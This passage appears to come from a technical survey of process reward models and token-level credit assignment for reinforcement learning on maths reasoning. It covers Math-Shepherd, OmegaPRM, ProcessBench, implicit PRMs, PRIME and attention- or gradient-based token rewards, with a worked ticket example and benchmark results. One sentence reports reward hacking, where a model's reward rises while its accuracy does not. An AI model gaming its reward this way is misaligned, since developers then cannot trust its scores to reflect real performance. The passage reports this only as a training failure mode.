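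The large PRM beat both a majority vote and an outcome reward model, which predicts only whether the final answer is right. The outcome model was trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment, the large PRM labelled the same solutions for several smaller reward models, and those trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. The large PRM also beat both alternatives on recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. With 100 solutions per question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

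### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labeller with resampling by a language model, the completer. If $k_t$ of its $n$ continuations from the end of step $t$ reach the right answer, the label is one of

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k_t \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k_t = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k_t}{n}$$

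With the typical counts from the ticket problem, the labels are:

| Step | Correct? | Right answers out of 10 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | yes | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | yes | 7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | no | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the ten continuations sampled after step 3 corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. The hard rule therefore labels the wrong step as good, and a PRM trained on these labels learns that the error is in step 4.

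Sampling more continuations makes this worse. If each continuation recovers with probability 0.1, at least one of $n$ recovers with probability $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 34% for 4 continuations, 57% for 8 and 97% for 32. *Math-Shepherd* likewise reports that its hard labels agreed with human labels on 86% of steps at four continuations, and that agreement fell as the number grew.

On hard problems, the opposite mistake of labelling a correct step 0 is more likely. This happens when all eight continuations fail, which has probability $0.95^8 = 0.66$ if the completer has only a 5% chance of success from that step.

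A stricter rule, such as requiring at least two successes, would prevent a single lucky continuation from getting a wrong step labelled good, but it would also mislabel more correct steps on hard problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on 3 million samples with eight continuations per step. Results got worse as the threshold rose, so the best rule was still to call a step good if any continuation succeeds. Mislabelling correct steps on hard problems therefore probably does more harm than missing errors on easy ones.

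One could also compare the success rate after a step with the rate just before it, which adjusts for the problem's difficulty. In the ticket problem, step 3 cuts the rate to a seventh, from 0.7 to 0.1, while a correct step on a hard problem would leave a low rate roughly unchanged. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses such a relative threshold for models that write software tests. Its researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46 (10.2%). People who review existing labels tend to leave doubtful ones alone, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher.

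The *Math-Shepherd* dataset covers about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with eight continuations per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer. At about eight steps per MATH solution, the MATH part alone needed around 17 million continuations, which still costs far less than paying people to label the steps. But the 86% agreement was measured on only 160 grade-school steps, with a 70-billion-parameter completer. Larger completers gave better labels, so the error rate in the dataset, which used the smaller one, is probably above 14%, especially on MATH.

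The labels were useful both for selecting solutions and for reinforcement learning. When the *Math-Shepherd* PRM selected among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 was 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for a majority vote. PPO with step rewards from the PRM raised another model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome model supplied the reward.

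*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed to label steps with OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. The completer runs $k$ continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then needs 4 checks instead of 16, and in general the number of continuations grows with $k \log M$ rather than $kM$ for $M$ steps.

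The search assumes that every check is correct. In the ticket problem, the check after step 2 succeeds, and the check after step 3 succeeds because of the one recovery, so OmegaPRM also puts the error in step 4. On a hard problem, one unlucky early check can send the search into a half that contains no error.

OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations and searches the wrong ones for further errors. To decide which continuation $r$ from position $s$ to examine next, it combines a bonus for rarely visited positions with the priority

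$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the share of successful continuations from $s$, $\mathrm{len}(r)$ is the length of the continuation, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $L$ are constants, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at most 1. The priority is highest for short wrong answers that began from a promising position, much like the convincing wrong solutions in PRM800K.

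Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million labels this way, without human annotators. Combining the resulting PRM with a vote over many answers raised Gemini Pro's score on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4%, though voting alone would have produced part of that gain.

### A language model as annotator

A language model can also read a solution and label each step directly. This requires one reading per solution instead of dozens of continuations, and a step's label does not depend on whether the solution later recovers from an error. However, the model's ability in the subject limits the accuracy of the labels.

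Agreement with a model's step labels depends heavily on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that search for documents before they answer, using labels from the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B. In an audit of 50 responses, human labels agreed with the model's 84% of the time. A second audit, by a stronger language model, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of that audit and were judged on whether they added useful information. That criterion is vaguer than mathematical correctness, so the low figure may not apply to mathematics.

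Zhang, Zheng and colleagues combined both automatic methods. They labelled 860,000 responses with continuations and again with a 72-billion-parameter language model, and kept only the roughly 40% where both methods put the first error in the same place. The two methods fail for different reasons, so they will rarely make the same mistake. In the ticket problem, the continuations put the first error at step 4 and a competent annotator puts it at step 3, so the filter drops the response instead of correcting the label. As a result, errors from which models often recover may be underrepresented in the training data.

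PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. This is because a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step trains the PRM to score that step as partly wrong.

### Finding the first error

Best-of-$N$ selection tests whether a PRM can pick a correct answer, but not whether it can locate the error in a wrong one. ProcessBench (2024) tests error location on mathematical solutions that range from grade-school to olympiad level. The PRM must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none, and identifying a neighbouring step is scored as incorrect.

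The benchmark's F1 score is not the usual one, which combines precision and recall. If $a$ is the accuracy on solutions that contain an error and $c$ the accuracy on fully correct ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

A PRM that marks every solution as correct has $c$ = 100% and $a$ = 0, so its F1 is 0. On the MATH part, a PRM trained on PRM800K located 48.0% of errors ($a$) and marked 90.1% of correct solutions as correct ($c$), which gives an F1 of 62.6.

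Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used both tests to compare sources of labels, starting each PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-8 accuracy is the average over seven sets of problems, and F1 the average over the four parts of ProcessBench:

| Source of labels | Training samples | Work for an eight-step solution | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64 continuations | 64.3% | 28.9 |
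| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 64 continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model, same responses | 860,000 | one reading by a 72-billion-parameter model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | a person reads up to the first error | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best F1 with the least data, while the new continuation labels gave the best answer selection. The differences in F1 are much larger than those in selection, which are small. A plain majority vote over the same eight answers reached 66.2%, more than any of the four PRMs. The improvement from the *Math-Shepherd* data to the new data may come from the larger dataset or from a better completer, since both changed.

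Continuation labels work well on easy problems but badly on hard ones. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, a PRM trained on them scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for one trained on human labels. On the OlympiadBench part, the PRM trained on continuation labels wrongly reported an error in 59% of fully correct solutions, compared with 13% for the one trained on human labels. One would expect this if many correct steps in hard problems were labelled 0 because no continuation succeeded.

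### Why good selectors can be bad at locating errors

A PRM can pick the right answer as long as it gives wrong solutions a lower overall score than right ones. Suppose it scores the four steps of the failed ticket response 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all four steps of a successful response 0.9. The products are 0.07 and 0.66, so the PRM selects the successful response. It would still fail on ProcessBench, because it wrongly places the error in step 4.

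Some PRMs' scores depend more on the answer than on the reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four published PRMs, including one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses.

In best-of-8 selection, a 72-billion-parameter outcome model reached 68.9%, close to the 69.3% of a PRM of the same size that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on filtered labels. When they used the outcome model to score each step separately, its F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

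Best-of-$N$ selection can penalise a PRM for correctly detecting an error. Models sometimes reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and do so more often as problems get harder. A PRM that detects the fault lowers the score of a response that best-of-$N$ counts as a success. ProcessBench contains 521 responses with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. On average across the benchmark's four parts, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in 3.8% of these responses, the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered labels in 53.9%.

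The method of combining step scores also matters. Continuation labels estimate the chance of success from each step onward, so multiplying them counts the same risk of failure more than once. For a correct solution with step values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.95 and 1, the product is 0.40 even though success is certain by the last step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for PRMs trained on continuation labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or language-model labels.

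A PRM with a poor ProcessBench score can still be useful for credit assignment. Soft continuation labels measure the completer's chance of success from each step, so they can be used to calculate advantages for the completer, though not for the policy being trained. Locating the first error, which ProcessBench tests, matters more for methods that reward correct steps or penalise incorrect ones.

The two 72-billion-parameter results date from January 2025, when 78.3 was the highest F1 of any PRM in the comparison. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a judge, reached 87.9. Stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so both figures are better read as lower bounds on current performance.

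ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every inference, and labels the first step that lacks a justification. A PRM trained on these labels should therefore flag errors too early by ProcessBench's standard. Across three stages of training, the number of early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that this explains most of its shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not audit the flags. Formal checking can also mislabel steps. In one case, it rejected a sound step because the translation gave a theorem's name in a form that the library did not accept.

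According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), PRMBench goes beyond marking the first error and labels each step with specific types of error, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model inserted errors into solutions, and people checked the results. This method gives control over which kinds of error appear, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a policy makes by itself.

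### Finding the weakest link from outcome labels

These methods all need a label for each step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead train a PRM using only the correctness of the final answer. They assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong, and the PRM learns to identify the wrong step.

Their PRM estimates $p_t$, the probability that the text up to the end of step $t$ contains an error. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole response:

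$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares $\hat p$ with the outcome, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, using cross-entropy. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights favour the steps that look most suspicious. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in the failed ticket response, the weights are:

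| Temperature | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Combined $\hat p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (maximum) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Very large (average) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Taking the maximum failed in practice, although it would express the assumption most directly. The end of the response is always enough to tell whether the answer is wrong, so the PRM learned to score only the last step and gave trivial values for all earlier ones. With the softer weights, every step gets some of the training signal.

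Whenever the response fails, training then also pushes the correct steps 1 and 2 towards "contains an error". Successful responses with similar openings push the other way. Jia and colleagues prove that the correct labels are the unique best solution if $\alpha$ is small enough and no correct opening is overwhelmingly more common in failed responses than in successful ones. Their main experiments used $\alpha = 1$, where the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. This weighting is closer to an average than to a maximum, so the proof may not cover those experiments.

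Jia and colleagues trained their PRM on *Math-Shepherd* solutions without the step labels. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model as in the comparison of label sources, it averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The best competing method, PQM, which uses continuation labels to rank steps by their value, averaged 38.1. However, Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by its score on the MATH part of the benchmark. Without that part, the lead shrinks to 37.3 against 36.2, and PQM is ahead on the two hardest parts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the lead over the next best method was larger, at 37.6 to 30.9.

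In best-of-$N$ selection on MATH500, the weakest-link PRM averaged 55.2% over three generators and three values of $N$, against 54.2% for the best alternative and 50.2% for a majority vote. Its main attraction is that it needs no continuations, so developers could retrain it with little compute as the policy changes.

Training the same base model on human step labels still gives a much higher F1, 56.5. Part of the gap seems to come from the outcome labels. Jia and colleagues also reduced PRM800K's step labels to one label per response, which recorded whether the response contained any error. A PRM trained on these labels with $\alpha = 0.2$ performed nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. These labels are cleaner than final-answer correctness because they also flag responses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

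### Linking step scores to the outcome

Conditional reward modelling uses outcomes differently. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$ given that everything before it was right. The probability of still being on track after step $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr)$$

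and the reward for a step is $\log(1-h(t))$, so the rewards of a whole response sum to $\log S(T)$. With plausible predictions for the ticket problem:

| Step | $h(t)$ | $S(t)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −1.61 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.11 |

For a successful response, the training loss is $-\log S(T)$. For a failed one whose first error is at step $z$, it is

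$$-\log\bigl(1-S(T)\bigr)\;-\;\log\Bigl[h(z)\prod_{t=1}^{z-1}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Computing the loss requires $z$, so outcome labels alone are not enough. Zhang, Shan and colleagues train on *Math-Shepherd* data, which includes step labels derived from continuations. If those labels wrongly place the ticket error in step 4, a model trained with conditional reward modelling learns the same mistake.

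An ordinary PRM also reads everything before the step it scores, although they contrast their method with PRMs that judge each step in isolation. If we write $r_t = 1 - h(t)$, the second term of the loss is identical to ordinary cross-entropy with labels up to the first error, and so is the loss for successful responses. Compared with a PRM trained that way, the only new part of the loss is $-\log(1-S(T))$, which ties the combined score of a failed response to its outcome.

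The method gains little in best-of-$N$ selection. With 32 solutions per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 56.6% on MATH500, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary PRM. With 8 solutions, it was slightly behind. It helps more in beam search, where scores have to be comparable between partial solutions. With 100 samples, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 63.0% on MATH500 with the method and 58.8% with the best alternative. The advantage disappeared on Llama 3.1 8B, at 41.0% against 41.3%.

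Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential, and also use it to train policies without any answer checker. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not cover that use, because it applies to bonuses added to the true reward. Without the true reward, only the sum $\log S(T)$ remains, so the policy learns to maximise the reward model's score for its response. In their experiments, this was less prone than training with other PRMs to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but accuracy does not.

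## Deriving token rewards without step labels

A step label applies to a whole line of reasoning, but the mistake may be a single token, such as a wrongly chosen plus sign in "72 + 10 = 82". Labelling tokens by hand would cost even more than labelling steps, so most token rewards come from models trained only on judgements of complete responses. Researchers have derived token rewards from these models' token probabilities, outputs for unfinished text, attention weights and gradients.

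### Likelihood ratios as token rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The original derivation treats each response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives DPO with each token as a separate action and finds that a DPO-trained model defines a reward for every token.

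They start from a policy that maximises its total reward minus a KL penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best achievable future reward from state $s$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same after token $a$, both with the penalty taken into account. The best policy then satisfies

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s) + V^*(s')$$

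where $s'$ is the state after the token. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and inserting the second gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The left side is the log-ratio, which is positive if the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model. When the only reward comes at the end of the response, $r$ is zero for every earlier token, so the log-ratio for those tokens equals the change in value. The two $V^*$ terms form a difference in potential, so by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, replacing $r$ with the log-ratio doesn't change the best policy.

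DPO itself uses no token rewards as training data. It adds up the log-ratios of each response and adjusts the model so that the preferred response $w$ gets a higher total than the rejected response $l$:

$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_t\mid w_{<t})} - \sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(l_t\mid l_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l_t\mid l_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

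Each total equals the reward of the response minus $V^*$ at the prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt, so that value cancels.

$V^*$ is not quite the chance of success. For an outcome reward $R$, it works out as

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

This is an average over the reference model's continuations that gives extra weight to the successful ones, and the extra weight grows as $\beta$ shrinks. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and the success rates from the ticket problem (0.5 at the prompt, then 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0), the ideal log-ratios are:

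| Step | Change in chance of success | Log-ratio, β = 1 | Log-ratio, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.10 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.88 |

With a small $\beta$, the occasional recovery after 82 keeps the value high, and most of the blame moves to the last line. The Best-of-32 prover had the same problem. The effect depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the rewards, so $\beta = 0.05$ does less harm if the rewards are much smaller than 1.

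In 2024 there was little evidence that real DPO models assign credit this way. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raising the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and changing the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios changed at both edits and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is an illustration, and they did not measure how often this happens.

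### An outcome model that doubles as a PRM

Preference pairs are unnecessary if a program can check the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a reward model $\pi_\theta$ whose score for a response is $r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. In one version, $\sigma(r_\theta(y))$ is the predicted probability that the answer is right, and training compares it with the actual outcome by cross-entropy. Stopping the sum at token $t$ gives a running score:

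$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

The reward of a step is the rise in $q$ over that step. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM.

The second equality is exact, but it holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the probabilities of all continuations sum to one. It ties the running score to the reward model's final score, which may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues also prove that $q_t$ lies between the average and the maximum of the final scores that the reference model's continuations would get. The average corresponds to soft continuation labels and the maximum to hard ones. Yuan and colleagues expect $q_t$ to be less affected by the errors of both, but a number between two biased estimates isn't necessarily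 closer to the truth than either.

They trained the reward model, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, on about 33,000 maths problems with eight responses each. They then used it for best-of-$N$ selection on MATH500, with three generators and up to 64 responses per problem. The DPO version averaged 50.4% and the cross-entropy version 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* on the same problems. *Math-Shepherd* needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Further training on step labels from continuations did not improve the results.

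Selecting responses by the Llama model's log-probabilities before DPO training already reached 45.8%, so DPO added 4.6 points. The training also lowered the model's own problem-solving accuracy from 45.2% to 25.8%, so developers should keep the reward model separate from the policy.

### PRIME keeps the reward model up to date

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's writing moves away from the text it learned from. Since the implicit PRM needs only final-answer labels, which reinforcement learning produces anyway, it can train alongside the policy. Cui and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards). Following the description in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which its authors have updated since, one round goes like this:

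1. The current policy writes a group of responses to each prompt.
2. A program marks every response right or wrong.
3. The implicit PRM trains on these marks, and its log-ratio with the reference model gives each token a reward.
4. For each token, PRIME adds up the rewards from there to the end of the response and compares them with those of the other responses in the group. It treats the outcome reward in the same way, and the sum of the two parts is the advantage.
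5. The policy trains on these advantages, and the next round uses the updated policy and reward model.

PRIME's baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other responses, and unlike GRPO, PRIME doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of four responses are right, a right one gets an outcome advantage of 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67.

Adding up the later rewards in step 4 blurs the credit again, because the intermediate values cancel as in potential-based shaping. Without discounting, each token's total is $r_\theta(y) - q_{t-1}$, the reward model's score for the whole response minus its running score just before the token. With the $\beta = 1$ column of the table, the four steps of the failed ticket response get −0.62, −0.71, −0.79 and −0.16, so the correct multiplication is penalised almost as much as the error.

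*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* compared PRIME with GRPO on the same 7-billion-parameter model and training data. PRIME averaged 41.0% on four maths test sets, against 36.1% for GRPO, but scored 26.2% on two programming sets, against 28.4% for GRPO. Wu, Tan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, were testing a rival method and had less reason to tune PRIME well. In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured PRIME's public 7-billion-parameter model at 50.1% on four maths sets and a model they had trained with GRPO at 51.2%. The two models had different training data, so the small gap is weak evidence about the method.

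PRIME also needs outcomes that are either right or wrong, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out. That paper instead trains its implicit reward model on preferences between responses.

### The same total can hide different token scores

The training of an implicit PRM checks only the total of the log-ratios, whereas its users read off the individual terms. Here are two ways to score the wrong line of the ticket response, with all other tokens at 0:

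| Token | Scoring A | Scoring B |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | +0.5 |
| + | −2 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| = | 0 | 0 |
| 82 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Both scorings give the response a 12% chance of being right, so they have the same training loss. Scoring A penalizes the plus sign, while scoring B rewards it and penalizes 82, which is the correct sum of 72 and 10.

Other responses could in principle show which scoring is right. Token probabilities must sum to one, so under scoring A the reward model has moved probability from the plus sign to alternatives such as the minus sign, and a successful response with "72 − 10" would support scoring A. Under scoring B, it has moved probability from 82 to some other number after "72 + 10 =". The policy almost never writes another number there, so hardly any training example could show that scoring B is wrong. With unlimited data on every possible response,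 the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues would leave only one solution, but eight responses per problem are far too few for that.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (ICML 2026) makes this objection and proposes a remedy. Its implicit prefix-value reward model predicts the probability that each partial response will lead to a correct final answer. A step's reward is the change in this predicted probability from before the step to after it. The model is therefore trained to predict the same quantity that is used to compute rewards, and the paper reports a marked improvement in F1 on ProcessBench.

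The training labels still come only from outcomes, so the model learns the correct value of 0.7 after "6 × 12 = 72" only if its training data contains enough responses with the same or a similar opening. PPO's value network has the same limitation, but a reward model can at least learn from a large stored dataset before policy training begins.

The same paper uses the predictions to update tokens that the policy did not sample. In the ticket problem, for instance, the minus sign would be a likely alternative to the plus sign. The reward model can score the text with either sign, and the update can then raise the probability of the minus sign without sampling another response. Updating alternative tokens gave limited gains with ordinary implicit rewards and consistent gains with the prefix-value model. One would expect this difference, since errors in the token scores affect more tokens when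 the update also covers alternatives.

### Reward models that score unfinished responses

A typical reward model for human preferences outputs a number at every token, but training uses only the last one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested whether such models score the response people preferred higher when they see only the first half of each response in a pair. For most model sizes, accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance.

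His method, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two terms to the usual preference loss. If $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $K$ is the last token, they are

$$L_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_{k<K}\bigl(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\bigr)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\bigr)^2$$

The notation $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the value in brackets as fixed, so only the earlier output moves towards the later one. The first term is smallest when each output equals the average final score of responses that begin with the same text. The second term pulls neighbouring outputs together, much as a value network learns from its own next prediction. Both weights must stay small. In one test with only the first term, a weight of 0.01 left accuracy on complete responses at about 92.7%, but a weight of 1 cut it to 72.8%.

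Nikulkov trained each kind of model on the same preference data and measured its accuracy on half-finished and complete responses:

| Starting model | Training | First half only | Complete response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Standard | 52.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Implicit PRM | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Temporally coherent | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | Standard | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | Implicit PRM | 78.3% | 82.6% |
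| Qwen3 32B | Temporally coherent | 88.9% | 93.6% |

The implicit PRM does well on the first half of a response, so its running totals are informative even if the rewards for single tokens are poorly determined. On the complete response, it falls 7 to 11 points behind standard training.

On ProcessBench, a coherent model trained on maths problems with final-answer labels reached an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best implicit PRM trained on the same data. The lead comes mainly from OlympiadBench, where the coherent model scored 34.8 and the implicit PRM 28.0. The implicit PRM was ahead on GSM8K. Both averages are far below the 78.3 reached by the 72-billion-parameter PRM trained with filtered step labels, though that model is also nine times larger.

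Since the coherent model predicts the final reward from partial text, it can also replace PPO's value network. Using one frozen model as both the reward and value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar reward scores. In a separate comparison, Nikulkov trained a small add-on to the reward model to serve as the value model. A judge model preferred the resulting policy's answers 33.7% of the time and the ordinary PPO policy's 34.3%, a statistical tie. The benefits shown so far are therefore lower memory use and faster training. Nikulkov did not test whether using the token scores as rewards produces a better policy, and he found that they only approximate the expected final score.

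### Splitting a score by attention

One can also leave the reward model unchanged and divide its final score among the tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun et al., 2024) does this using the model's attention weights, which determine how much information its last position takes from each earlier token. The method averages these weights over the attention heads of the last layer, rescales them to sum to one, and gives each token its weight times the final score. The reward model already computes the attention weights during scoring, so the method adds almost no computation.

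If the failed ticket response scores −1 and its steps have attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, their rewards are −0.1, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. A correct step in a response with a negative score can therefore get a smaller penalty, but not a positive reward. A high weight also doesn't indicate whether the token raised or lowered the score.

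Chan and colleagues write the method as potential-based shaping to prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Their potential uses the final score and the attention weights of the completed response, so it is a function of the current text only if that text determines the rest of the response. It does when the policy always picks the most probable token. For sampled text, they propose averaging over the possible endings, but training uses only the one that occurred.

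They report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue, and sometimes a better final policy. But attention performs poorly at finding errors. In Nikulkov's comparison, it reached an F1 of 24.7 on ProcessBench, against 43.2 for the implicit PRM.

### Splitting a step score by influence

Wu and colleagues measure a token's influence more directly, by how much a PRM's score changes when that token loses its meaning. Their method, process-to-token attribution (P2T), appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. A language model represents each token as a vector, its embedding. If $R(E)$ is the score for a sequence of embeddings $E$, the influence of token $i$ is

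$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

where $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ that of a padding token, which carries no content. Suppose the PRM scores "72 + 10 = 82" at 0.2 and would score it 0.7 with the plus sign blanked out. The influence of the plus sign is then −0.5.

Computing the exact difference requires running the PRM again for every token. The approximation on the right is a first-order Taylor expansion, which needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole sequence. It is accurate for small changes in the embedding, but blanking out a token can cause a large change. Averaging gradients at several points between the two embeddings raised the trained policy's accuracy from 52.6% to 53.8%, but required extra passes.

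The influences then enter the token reward:

$$R_i = R + \omega R\,\frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{I_j}}$$

with $\omega = 0.6$, and training adds $\alpha R_i$ to the GRPO advantage of the token. Wu and colleagues write that the token rewards sum to the original score, but with this formula they sum to $(N+\omega)R$. For a step of 20 tokens with a score of 0.8, each token gets 0.8 plus a share of 0.48, or 0.024 on average. For models that reason briefly, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the influence term changes a token's advantage by at most 0.048, compared with a typical outcome advantage of around 1. A harmful token also still gets a positive share, because exponentials are never negative.

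The reported gains are large for such a small adjustment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.3% on the AIME 2024 competition with P2T and 28.8% with outcome-only GRPO. The average gain over five maths test sets was 6.3 points.

The AIME figure is the average over eight responses to each of 30 problems, so the 11.5-point difference corresponds to about three and a half problems. Its standard error from sampling the responses is at most about 4.3 points, so sampling chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and two runs of the same method can also differ by several points.

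P2T also has access to a trained PRM, which the GRPO baseline lacks. An ablation on the same model separates the two effects:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.0% |
| Outcome and step scores from the PRM | 50.6% |
| Outcome and P2T token rewards | 53.8% |

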